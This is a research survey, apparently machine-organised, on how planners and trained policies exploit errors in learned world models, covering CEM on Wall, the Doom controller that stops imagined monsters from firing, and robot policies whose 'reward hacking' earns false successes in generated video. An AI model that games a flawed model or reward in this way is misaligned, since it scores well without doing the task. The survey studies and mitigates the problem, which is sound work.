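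Most of the damage on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half of the change in position that an action causes. The failing plans exploited this error with moves that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that CEM lost fell from 52% to 5%, and its final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Fine-tuning on the original labels gave only 0.42 on a sample of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the additional training. The model's validation loss had looked normal throughout.

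The error is much the same wherever the agent is, so an actor trained in the uncorrected model would encounter it in every imagined rollout, and training in many states would do little to protect against it. The Wall result from Tian and colleagues shows that such an error can greatly reduce a planner's performance. It does not show that the error hurts a planner more than it would hurt an actor, because they did not train one.

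### Detecting and preventing the failures

Some failing plans contained moves larger than any in the training data, which suggests limiting every sampled move to the recorded range. On Wall, this limit cut the share of solved problems lost from 52% to 37% and raised success to 0.52. On TwoRoom, the share lost fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70. On Cube, only 3% of moves had been out of range, and the share lost stayed at 16%. The planner there had combined ordinary moves into sequences that the model mispredicted.

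An agent could also try to recognize a bad plan before executing it. Tian and colleagues tested several measures for telling plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, and the best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63. Measures of how extreme the moves were scored at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. Measures based on the prediction fail because the search has already selected plans whose predicted outcome resembles the goal. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

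Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) had already penalized unfamiliar plans in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They trained a denoising autoencoder on the same trajectories as the model. The autoencoder learns to restore corrupted examples, so it changes familiar trajectories little and unfamiliar ones more, and the planner can penalize large changes. This improved planning both with and without gradients. The paper also reports an early case of the pattern on Wall, in which real return fell over the planning iterations while predicted return stayed high. The penalty applies to states and actions together, which may be why it can catch plans whose predicted states look ordinary.

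Tian and colleagues propose a remedy, the round-trip check, that also compares actions with states. They trained a small network to infer the action between two consecutive states. The planner applies this network to the model's predicted states and compares the inferred action with the planned one. If a plan includes a large move but the predicted states look like the result of a small one, the plan is inconsistent with the model's prediction.

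These models predict only one state for every five moves, and many sequences of five moves connect the same two states. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five. On TwoRoom it predicted the sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the individual moves did no better than guessing their average. The planner minimizes

$$\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a),$$

where $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$, $r(a)$ is the mismatch between planned and inferred sums, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model wrongly prefers a bad plan $b$ to a good plan $g$. The check reverses that preference if

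$$\lambda\,[r(b)-r(g)] > \hat c(g)-\hat c(b).$$

The mismatch only has to be larger for the bad plan by enough to outweigh the higher score the model wrongly gives that plan, even if mismatch is not a reliable sign of bad plans in general.

With the check, CEM's final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, while planning time increased by at most 3.1%. On Wall, the check worked better than stopping the search at its best round (0.56) or penalizing plans on which five versions of the model disagreed (0.61). The check did not significantly improve success in the six combinations that had lost few problems, and success fell in some of them, for example from 0.67 to 0.52 with JEPA-WM on Push-T. A designer would therefore want to measure the losses before adding the penalty.

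### Other tests of larger budgets

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the number of updates a planner made for a single decision. The planner was a small trained network that repeatedly updates a plan, using the gradient of the predicted cost, and returns the lowest-cost plan it has scored. Chen tested eight Push-T scenes with each of two related world models, for 16 cases. In each case, the agent replayed the same first ten commands, and the planner then made 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next decision and 8 for every later one.

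The agent succeeded in 9 of the 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. The extra updates turned no failure into a success, and both new failures occurred in the same scene. With one model, going from 4 to 8 updates lowered the predicted cost of the chosen plan from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. With the other, going from 8 to 12 lowered it from 21.7 to 7.5 and also turned a success into a failure. This is clear evidence that a single longer search can make an episode fail, but one scene isn't enough to estimate how often that happens or to identify the cause. Chen lists inaccurate predictions, a poor measure of distance to the goal, unfamiliar actions and the effects of later decisions as possible causes.

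Jia and colleagues compared CEM with 300 and 1,200 candidates per round, using two models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. On Push-T, where they had found that search was the bottleneck, the real cost tended to follow the predicted cost as the number of candidates grew, reliably with DINO-WM and less clearly with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, where the models scored plans badly, the real cost did not follow the predicted cost. The number of Metaworld tasks solved, out of 112, went from 45 to 43 with one model and from 27 to 34 with the other, and neither change is distinguishable from chance.

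Across a wider range of budgets, success usually plateaus. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) ran CEM with 12 budgets, from 60 to 30,000 sequences per plan. Success leveled off at 86% on a two-room navigation task, 68% on moving a cube and 76% on Reacher, while the best setting on Push-T reached 90%. A plateau can hide gains and losses that cancel out. On Cube, Tian and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.64 after both 30 and 60 rounds, even though the 60-round search failed on a sixth of the problems that the 30-round search had solved.

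In the largest of these comparisons, better optimization mostly did no harm, but it often didn't help. Cai and colleagues used gradients to refine CEM's best candidates and compared this with using the same planning budget for more samples. They tested 52 frozen models from TD-MPC2, an agent that plans three steps ahead and uses a critic to estimate later rewards. In an initial analysis, refinement produced plans with better predicted scores than plain CEM's for 51 of the 52 models. In the main comparison, it raised the average return by 67.8 points on the ten models with the largest predicted improvements, most of which controlled simulated dogs or humanoids. On the other 42, the average gain was 0.2 points, and returns fell on some models. The short planning horizon may have limited the harm from plans whose predicted scores were too high.

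### A better search on the same models

A planner can also improve without a larger search budget. Yin and colleagues changed how CEM samples its moves and cut failures from 135 to 61 over 1,188 episodes, using the same models, cost functions and number of sequences. The new planner succeeded more often in all nine combinations of three models (DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and DDP-WM, a newer model with a different predictor) and three tasks (Push-T, Wall and PointMaze).

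DINO-WM and DDP-WM take moves in blocks of five. In the Push-T training data, the moves within a block are similar, so 79% of the variation lies in the block averages, which have a standard deviation of 0.89. The released planner draws all five moves independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. These draws largely cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45. In its first round, the planner therefore samples a block average at least 0.89 from zero only 4.7% of the time. The new planner, rate-matched CEM, draws one move and repeats it five times, which raises the figure to 37% and lets it explore the broad, sustained movements in the recordings.

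Yin and colleagues conclude that at least 55% of the original failures were search error. Their argument uses only the failure counts. They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, cost and budget, and they assign the remaining failures to the search. The best possible planner is unknown, but it can do no worse than rate-matched CEM, so at most 61 failures are model error and at least 74 are search error. (Allowing for sampling error lowers the minimum share to 38%.)

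Exploitation counts as search error here because the model's mistake makes failure possible but not inevitable. If the released planner clips the door frame and rate-matched CEM goes through the middle of the door, the failure counts as search error, just as it would if the released planner had never sampled a working path.

On Push-T, more of the improvement seems to come from finding plans that the released CEM planner missed. In 24 tasks that Yin and colleagues examined with JEPA-WM, the released planner's moves never left the range of the training data, so the improvement didn't come from bringing them back into it. The released planner's plans had a median predicted cost of 0.089 and a median true cost of 0.147. For rate-matched CEM, the medians were 0.075 and 0.081. The better search found plans with lower predicted costs, and those predictions were also closer to the true costs.

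Repeating moves both widens the planner's search and restricts it to fewer plans, and either effect could reduce exploitation. In two further tests with DDP-WM, the wider search mattered more. On Push-T, the planner failed 13 times when it repeated moves for only the first 15 rounds and could then adjust each move separately, compared with 14 times when it repeated them throughout. When it repeated moves but started with the released planner's narrower spread of block averages, the improvement disappeared on all three tasks.

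These results are compatible with the losses on Wall. The standard evaluations of DINO-WM and DDP-WM on Wall and PointMaze let the agent plan up to three times and stop each search after 10 rounds, just before CEM's plans on Wall began to deteriorate. Better search can greatly improve the plans of a planner that searches badly, but continuing to search after finding a good plan can replace it with a worse one.

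### Executing an average or a single plan

CEM executes the average of its best plans, while NG, a planner that comes with JEPA-WM, executes the single plan the model scores best. Yin and colleagues ran both on the same 24 Push-T tasks, with independent moves and with repeated ones. The last column gives the share of five-move displacements that fell outside the range of the training data.

| Moves | Planner | Median true cost | Median predicted cost | Tasks solved | Outside training range |
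|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | CEM | 0.147 | 0.089 | 17 of 24 | 0% |
| Independent | NG | 0.278 | 0.123 | 11 of 24 | 5.6% |
| Repeated | CEM | 0.081 | 0.075 | 21 of 24 | 0.7% |
| Repeated | NG | 0.535 | 0.132 | 6 of 24 | 35.4% |

With repeated moves, NG's plans left the training range about fifty times as often as CEM's, and the median true cost of NG's plans was four times the predicted cost. Repeating one move takes the agent far in one direction. If the model is wrong about where that leads, the plan with the best score may be the one whose outcome the model mispredicts most, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. CEM averages about 30 good plans, which moderates an extreme move unless most of those plans share it.

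NG also uses a different search algorithm, so averaging is not the only difference. Averaging does not always prevent exploitation, since the CEM plans that failed on Wall were also averages. Repeated moves raised NG's successes on the navigation tasks, from 35 to 54 of 96 on Wall and from 75 to 90 on PointMaze, but lowered them from 52 to 34 on Push-T.

### A search that misses the flaw

A planner can also avoid exploiting a flaw in its model because its search rarely reaches the states where the model is wrong. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied a cart on a track with a small reward on the left and a large one behind a wall on the right. The model was a hand-written program that matched the real dynamics exactly, except that it omitted the wall.

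One planner used random shooting, which samples a set of action sequences once and executes the first action of the best one. Its candidates included a sequence that pushed right at full force throughout. The planner drove the cart into the wall and kept it there in every episode, at all seven wall positions. With the wall at position 8, its average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with a correct model.

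A CEM planner with the same flawed model earned returns identical to those it earned with the correct model on all five wall positions tested. With the wall at position 8, about 7.7% of the trajectories simulated by random shooting crossed the missing wall, compared with about 0.0014% of CEM's. The difference depended on whether any candidate reached the false route to the large reward, not on the number of candidates, since CEM scored more sequences per decision (320, against about 200).

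As Aguilar Martín points out, a search that misses an imaginary reward can also miss a real one. On a similar task with a pendulum, CEM earned between 15.4 and 16.5 with a correct model, while random shooting earned 20.1. The wall result covers only one configuration of CEM, and a wider search might have found the gap. Sustained moves let a planner reach distant states in its model, as they did for rate-matched CEM, and whether that helps depends on how accurate the model is there.

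### Planners that follow gradients

Because a learned model is differentiable, a planner can also start from one random plan and repeatedly adjust its moves in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared such a planner with CEM on 50 PointMaze trajectories. The gradient planner steadily lowered its predicted cost without lowering the true cost, so the gap between the two grew. CEM had practically no gap. This result supports the view that gradients lead more directly to a model's errors than sampling does, but PointMaze is a favorable case for CEM. It is one of the two combinations in which Tian and colleagues found that CEM lost no solved problems.

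Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the model for gradient planning. In the first, they ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator and fine-tuned the model on the results. In the second, they made small changes to the recorded actions and image features, choosing the changes that most increased the model's error. They then trained the model to predict the recorded outcome despite these changes, which discourages abrupt changes in its predictions.

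| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After fine-tuning on its own plans | After adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own failures helped only on PointMaze and didn't shrink the prediction gap there. Adversarial fine-tuning shrank the gap, and the gradient planner then matched or beat CEM on all three tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that the fine-tuning also smoothed the predicted cost as a function of the actions. They infer that the gradient planner had been getting stuck in false minima on an uneven cost surface, and that missing data was not the main problem.

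### What replanning repairs

Replanning can make up for a bad plan if the agent ends up somewhere from which the next search does better. This happened often on Wall and PointMaze, where rate-matched CEM with DINO-WM and DDP-WM left 110 of 600 episodes unsolved after its first plan and only 19 after its second. Replanning helped much less on Push-T. The released planner with DDP-WM left 23 of 150 episodes unsolved after one plan and 19 after three.

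Replanning can also hide how often single plans fail. Using the released Wall protocol, which has 10-round searches, Tian and colleagues found that CEM's first plan solved 54% of problems, or 66% with the round-trip check. After a second plan, the rates were 88% without the check and 89% with it. A benchmark that reported only the final rates would show almost no benefit from the check. On Cube, the benefit remained after replanning, with 81% success using the check and 70% for CEM alone.

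Sometimes searching again doesn't correct the earlier mistake. In the scene where extra updates did harm, Chen's agent replanned every five commands and still failed to reach the goal within its 50-command limit. In Aguilar Martín's cart task, the random-shooting planner searched again at all 80 steps. The cart stayed at the wall, the model still had no wall in it, and each search returned a push to the right.

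To break this cycle, Aguilar Martín gave the planner a memory of failed predictions. Whenever an outcome differed from the prediction, the planner marked the predicted position and cut off any later imagined path that crossed it. One collision was enough to break the cycle in every setting of the cart and pendulum tasks. The remaining loss depended on how long the agent took to reach the obstacle. With the nearest wall, the cart lost 29% of the gain in return over random actions that a correct model would have achieved. With the farthest wall, which took 29 of its 80 steps to reach, it lost 81%.

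The method worked less well on a plane with round patches that stop the agent. Among paths that are cut off, the planner ranks those that stay farther from its marks higher. On a track, this rule makes the agent turn back, but beside a round patch it doesn't determine which way the agent should go. With the patches at their farthest setting, the agent got stuck against a patch in 7 of 20 episodes.

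## Training runs in which policies exploited the model

Training a policy in advance does not prevent exploitation. In an early and well-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulation of a video game. The agent did no search when it acted, yet it learned to rely on the monsters behaving differently in the simulation than in the game.

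### Monsters that never fired

The game was a Doom scenario in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model on them to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller inside the model with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that resembles CEM but samples the weights of a policy instead of sequences of moves.

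In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some games, kept the imagined monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. This did not work on the real monsters. The controller had only 1,088 weights, so even a very small policy can exploit a model. It also received the model's internal memory as an input, which probably helped it steer the model toward futures without fireballs.

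Ha and Schmidhuber tried to remedy the exploitation by making the model's predictions more random. The model outputs a probability distribution over possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how much samples from it vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where a player moving at random averages 210.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Prediction gap |
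|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random play in the game. Exploitation does not explain all of this gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, because the model never produced the less likely futures in which fireballs appear. An error shared by all controllers can be harmless if it preserves their ranking, but this one let nearly all of them survive, so training had almost no basis for choosing among them. The moves that suppressed fireballs in the early runs are better evidence of exploitation, although Ha and Schmidhuber described them without counting how often they occurred.

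A higher temperature made the imagined game harder than the real one, and the controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. The real score was lower for the controller trained at 1.30. A designer can find the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game.

### Policies that overfit a single model

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) found that a policy trained inside a single neural network tends to move into regions where the network had little training data. In their experiments with simulated robots that learn to swim, hop and run, the predicted return kept rising after the real return had stopped improving. Training several models is another way to keep a policy from relying on one model's errors.

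The researchers replaced the single model with an ensemble, typically of five networks that started from different random weights and learned from the same data. A randomly chosen network predicted each imagined step, so the policy gained little from an error that only one network made. The researchers also checked regularly whether the policy was still improving when tested in at least 70% of the networks. If it wasn't, they stopped training it and gathered new data. Policies trained with 5, 10 or 20 networks did better than those trained with one.

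An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different errors. If the training data contain a mistake, every member may learn it. On the Wall task, where the recorded positions were wrong, penalizing plans on which five models disagreed helped CEM, but correcting the positions helped it more.

### How training finds a flaw

Suppose a Dreamer-style actor is learning Wall in a model that wrongly lets it slide through the door frame. At first it does this only by accident, say in one of every 1,000 moves near the door. If 1% of the 40,000 imagined moves in a batch happen near the door, the actor slides through the frame about once every two or three batches. Each time, the imagined return exceeds the critic's estimate, and training makes the move slightly more likely. These small changes are stored in the actor's weights, where they add up over thousands of batches and may remain after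 training ends. A planner, by contrast, discards its search after each decision.

An actor that learns to clip the frame when approaching from the lower left also becomes more likely to clip it from nearby positions. If the model makes the same error there, rollouts from those positions reinforce the behavior further. If the error exists in only one spot, rollouts from the other positions end in imagined collisions, which push the actor back toward the middle of the door.

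The critic can spread the error further. As it learns the inflated returns, the return from clipping the door frame stops exceeding its estimate, so training reinforces that move less. But the critic now also overrates the states that lead to the frame, which makes earlier moves toward those states look better than they are. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) discount future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step for their agent Dreamer 4. At that rate, a false reward of 1 can add 0.74 to the estimated value of a state 100 steps earlier, even if every imagined rollout is much shorter, so an error at the door could influence what the actor does across the room.

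### A controlled test of the critic's role

*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) tested how false values spread in Dyna agents. These agents learn to estimate the value of each action in each state, using both real experience and transitions that a model predicts. They take the action with the highest estimated value, without searching ahead.

In the main experiment, the agent moves around a grid of 42 by 42 cells and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the middle. It cannot enter the cells along the border. The researchers gave it a model whose only error was predicting that the agent could enter those cells, and they set all values to 1 at the start. Real experience could never lower the values of the border cells, because the agent never reached them.

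Five agents each used the model's predictions in a different way. Three sometimes adjusted the value of a real state toward the value of a simulated one. The other two ran the model backward from a real state to predict what might have come before it, then adjusted the predicted state's value toward the real state's value. All five made nearly the same number of updates over 250,000 steps. The first three earned a little reward early on and then stalled, while the other two kept reaching the goal. After 100,000 steps, high values had spread from the border into the neighboring cells in the three failing agents, and they kept walking toward the border.

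This is strong evidence that a critic can turn a small error in the model into persistently bad behavior. It does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers built in both the false transition and the high starting values. They also tested learned models on three standard tasks. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three methods did worse than Q-learning, which learns from real experience alone. On Cartpole, two of the three did better, apparently because the extra practice helped more than the false values hurt.

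Updating the model during training did not reliably solve the problem. An agent that pursues falsely high values collects data where the model is wrong, but it avoids falsely low ones, so the model gets no data to correct them.

### Robot policies trained in generated video

Researchers now train robot policies inside models that generate video. The policies are usually vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. A VLA model first learns to imitate human demonstrations. It is then trained in the video model, which predicts the frames that follow each movement, while a learned reward predictor estimates whether the task succeeded. If the generated video ends in success but the same movements would fail on the robot, training still reinforces those movements.

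Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing video models often show near misses as successes, with the robot grasping an object even though its gripper is slightly out of place. They trained a video model that also predicts success, and checked its predictions against 50 recorded attempts per task. For a real robot, it correctly predicted the outcome of 94% of attempts at placing a cup on a plate and 78% of attempts at pushing a cube into a dustpan.

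Even these error rates could matter a great deal, because the policies rarely succeeded before practicing in the model. The cube policy initially succeeded in 26.7% of real attempts. If the predictor were equally likely to misjudge successes and failures, about 44% of that initial policy's imagined successes would be false. The cup policy started at 13.3%, and under the same assumption 29% of its imagined successes would be false, even though its predictor was more accurate. Liu and colleagues did not count the false successes that occurred during training.

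Their training method, GRPO, could amplify such errors. It runs the policy eight times from the same starting point and reinforces the runs that did better than the group's average. In the standard version, a single success among eight runs gets about 2.6 times as much weight as each success in a group where half succeed. One false success can therefore have a large effect while the policy is still weak, when successes are rare.

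After a first round of practice, the cube policy settled on poor behavior such as moving in front of the cube. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the video model representing spatial detail poorly. Their explanation is plausible but unmeasured, since they give examples without a count. The policy still succeeded more often on the real robot than it had before this practice. The researchers then recorded the trained policies on the robot, added the recordings to the data, retrained the video model, and trained new policies in it from the same starting point.

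*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also updated a video model with recordings of the policy that had trained in it, and tested the effect on two groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark. The table gives success rates outside the video model for both studies.

| Task | Before practice | After practice, no refresh | After practice with a refreshed model |
|---|---|---|---|
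| Placing a cup (real robot) | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Pushing a cube (real robot) | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 63.6% | 75.4% | 84.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 36.4% | 76.2% | 80.8% |

After the refresh, the real robot succeeded four more times in 30 attempts on each task, which could be due to chance. The new policies were trained from scratch, so longer training of the same policy cannot explain the gain. But the refreshed model had also learned from more data, which might have helped no matter which policy produced the data.

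Jiang and colleagues tested that explanation. Their first video model learned from 1,500 recordings of the initial policy. Adding 1,000 more recordings of that policy raised average success on the two LIBERO groups from 75.8% to 77.5%. When the 1,000 added recordings came from the trained policy instead, average success rose to 82.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model on the trained policy's behavior, which suggests that training had moved the policy into situations the first model predicted badly.

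They also have the most direct measurement of a growing gap in these video models. Before the refresh, the policy's success rate in the model could keep rising while its rate in the LIBERO simulator lagged. Afterward, the two agreed more closely. They plot these curves but don't state the size of the gap. They also don't report that success in the simulator fell, so this is evidence of a prediction gap and not of an exploitation loss.

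Other failures are harder to attribute to exploitation. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with WMPO, an earlier method that treats the video model as an ordinary simulator. On a robot arm with imprecise control, WMPO raised average success only from 15.5% to 18.9%, while their method reached 28.9%. They suggest that WMPO's policies were more vulnerable to the model's errors. But the two methods use different video models and different starting points for practice, and nobody counted false successes on this robot. Weak training signals could produce the same result without exploitation.

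Practice in a flawed model can still be better than the available alternatives. One comparison gave two methods the same 2,500 recorded attempts for each of four LIBERO task groups. Training directly in the LIBERO simulator raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using the attempts to build and update a video model, then having the policy practice in that model, raised it from 40.5% to 69.5%.

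### Why these runs do not settle the comparison

None of these studies tested a planner in the same model, so they show that trained policies can exploit models, but not whether policies do so more or less than planners would. In the Doom model at a temperature of 0.10, a planner would have predicted survival for almost every plan, and might have played no better than the controller. In the grid with the false border, a planner that summed predicted rewards without a critic would have had no reason to head for the border, because the model predicted no reward there.

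A planner that searched widely over movements might also have found errors that the robot policies missed, producing stranger video and more false successes. The policies started from human demonstrations and changed gradually, so they probably tried only a small part of what the video model could generate.

### Safeguards in imagination training

Most safeguards either make the model more accurate where the policy is likely to go or keep the policy where the model is already accurate. Liu and colleagues made the model more accurate by including near misses in its training data. The generated video ended in the right outcome for 90% of real-robot attempts with the near misses and 54% without them. They also trained the reward predictor jointly with the video model, which improved both the reward and the video. Without the reward predictor, the video ended in the right outcome for 80% of attempts.

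Shorter predictions leave less time for errors to accumulate. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to MBPO, an agent that limits the length of its imagined rollouts. Robot tasks often need long rollouts because the reward comes only at the end. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some rollouts from recorded moments shortly before the policy tends to fail, so the video model has to predict only the decisive part of the task. Removing these starting points lowered average success from 82.5% to 79.7%. A follow-up, *WoVR+* (2026), keeps the framework but redesigns the model and the practice procedure for longer tasks with several cameras.

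Dreamer 4 relies mainly on keeping the policy close to its data. It learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never tried its policy in the game during training, so real experience could not correct the policy if it learned to exploit the model. The agent first learned to imitate the recorded players, then practiced inside the model, where it was penalized for actions that a frozen copy of the imitating policy would be unlikely to choose. Every imagined rollout also started from a recorded situation.

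Two other choices could reduce false successes in the model itself. Half of the data used to train the policy consisted of sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues left these out when training the model's predictions at that stage, to avoid "optimistic generations", since a model trained on too many successes might predict success too readily. They also kept information about the assigned task out of the part of the network that predicts the future. Otherwise, the model might have learned to predict that a player told to mine iron will find some, whatever the player does.

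The training rule may have helped too. It uses only whether an imagined return was above or below the critic's estimate, not by how much, so a greatly overrated action gets no more reinforcement than a slightly overrated one. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance tasks with different reward scales, not to prevent exploitation, and it does not stop a policy from exploiting a small error that recurs often.

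They tested the agent in the real game over 1,000 episodes, before and after practice in the model.

| Item obtained | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The gains on the harder items mean that the practice taught the agent something that works in the game. The small drop for cobblestone could be due to chance. The model remembers only 9.6 seconds of play and sometimes changes items in the player's inventory without cause, and a policy might have exploited these flaws. Hafner and colleagues did not compare imagined with real success rates, refresh the model or repeat the training without the safeguards. The safeguards may have prevented serious exploitation, or the policy may have improved despite some false successes.

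## Planners and trained policies compared on the same model

If a planner and a trained controller use the same frozen model, they face the same prediction errors. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) came close to comparing the two directly in *LePlanner*. They trained a controller through a frozen LeWM model and tested it against the CEM planner on that model, with the same starting states and goals. On Push-T, their controller succeeded far more often than CEM when both replanned frequently. But the two optimized different objectives, which may account for much of the difference.

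### A controller trained through a frozen model

LePlanner plans five blocks of five moves each. A network with 6.8 million parameters generates a first plan from three recent images and an image of the goal. The frozen model predicts the state after each block. The network then uses these predicted states and their distances from the goal to revise the whole plan. After three revisions, the agent executes either the first block or all five, then plans again.

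Each version of the plan takes five model predictions, so the four versions take 20, compared with 45,000 for a CEM plan. The controller does most of its computation during training. Over 20,000 training steps with 128 examples each, it used about 51 million predictions for Push-T, as many as CEM uses for about 1,140 plans. If CEM replans after every block, it reaches that total in about 114 full-length episodes. This count excludes the extra computation needed for gradients in training.

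Training passes gradients back through the model and adjusts the controller so that its plans end closer to the goal in the model's predictions, rather than teaching it to imitate the recorded moves. The controller could therefore learn to exploit the model's errors, much as a gradient planner can.

Bansal and colleagues tested each controller on the same 50 Push-T episodes.

| Controller | Replanning after every block | Executing whole plans |
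|---|---|---|
| CEM | 34% | 90% |
| LePlanner, older objective | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, final objective | 94% | 88% |

With 50 episodes, each episode accounts for two percentage points. The difference between 94% and 34% is 30 episodes, far too many to be due to chance, but 88% and 90% differ by only one. Bansal and colleagues treat differences below about eight points as noise.

The paper's abstract reports a higher Push-T success rate, 98%, from a selected set of tasks. The researchers drew 11 sets and planned to report the first on which the controller exceeded 96% under both replanning schedules. No set did, so they reported the best one. Across all 11 sets, the controller averaged 94.5% when replanning after every block and 87.5% when executing whole plans, close to the figures in the table.

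### Why frequent replanning hurt CEM

CEM succeeded 90% of the time when the agent executed its plans in full, which suggests that the plans did not exploit the model badly. Under this schedule, the agent makes 25 moves before it observes its state again, so it cannot correct an overrated plan partway through. Replanning after every block should have made the model's errors matter less, because the agent then executes only the first block of each plan, which the model predicts most accurately. In one Push-T rollout that Bansal and colleagues examined, the prediction error grew from 0.009 after the first block to 0.074 after the fifth.

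CEM's objective is a better explanation. LeWM's planner scores a plan only by its predicted distance from the goal after the last block. The goals in these tests were 25 recorded moves from the start, so the first 25-move plan was about the right length. But when the agent replans after one block, the new plan again allows 25 moves to reach the goal. The agent can therefore keep approaching the goal while putting off its arrival, which Bansal and colleagues call "horizon-reset procrastination".

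They discovered the problem in their own controller. Under the older objective, the controller planned to arrive in the fifth block even if the goal was only one block away. In their example of such a goal, the predicted distances after each block are 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.014 for a plan that arrives promptly, and 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014 for a slow one. An objective that uses only the last distance rates the two plans equally.

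The final objective uses the time at which the recorded trajectory reached the goal. If it did so after block $q$ of $H$, the controller minimizes

$$d_q + \frac{\lambda}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H} d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the predicted distance after block $j$. The first term penalizes late arrival and the second penalizes moving away afterward. With $q=1$ and the weight $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the prompt plan scores 0.022 and the slow one 0.106. The controller does not receive $q$ when it acts, so it has to judge from the images how soon it can arrive.

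More time did not help the controller trained on the older objective. Its success rate was 50% with a limit of 50 moves, 48% with 100 and 50% with 200. Bansal and colleagues fitted a simple relation between the distance from the goal at one replan, $D_n$, and at the next:

$$D_{n+1} = cD_n + b.$$

If $c$ is less than 1, repeated replanning brings the distance to $b/(1-c)$ and no lower. For the older objective, $c$ was 0.579 and $b$ was 0.041, so the distance settled at about 0.097. For the final objective, $c$ was 0.392 and $b$ was 0.024, so it settled at about 0.039. The researchers infer from the success rates that the larger distance exceeded the task's tolerance.

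They ruled out model error as the cause of the drop because it also appeared in a separate evaluation based on ground-truth states. In that evaluation, success was 43% when replanning after every block and 90% when executing whole plans.

This diagnosis concerns their controller, and they did not repeat it for CEM. Chen provides a little evidence that CEM has the same problem. LeWM's CEM planner solved two Push-T scenes when it replanned every 25 moves but neither when it replanned every 5, even though it scored ten times as many sequences with the more frequent replanning. The test covered only two scenes, and the planner also received three past images instead of one when it replanned every 5 moves.

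The older objective differed slightly from CEM's because it also included a term for distance along the path. When Bansal and colleagues removed that term and trained on the final distance alone, the controller's success rate with replanning after every block fell to 18%. The closest comparison is CEM's 34%, which was obtained with the same model, horizon and distance measure. The trained controller succeeded in eight fewer episodes than the planner. The sample is small, and both controllers were probably failing because they postponed arrival, so this comparison is not good evidence about exploitation either.

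Exploitation by CEM is more plausible on Cube, where LePlanner led CEM by 12 to 24 points across six sets of tasks even when both executed whole plans. Postponed arrival is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap. Tian and colleagues had found that CEM's final plans on Cube, with LeWM, failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. LePlanner may have led because it avoided some of those failures, because it found good plans that CEM never sampled, or both. Bansal and colleagues did not test which.

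### A perfect model with a bad target

An objective based on distance can stop a planner even if the model makes no errors. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove this with an agent that moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ toward a goal at $s=2$. Each move advances $s$ by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five moves ahead. The squared distance from the goal is

$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2.$$

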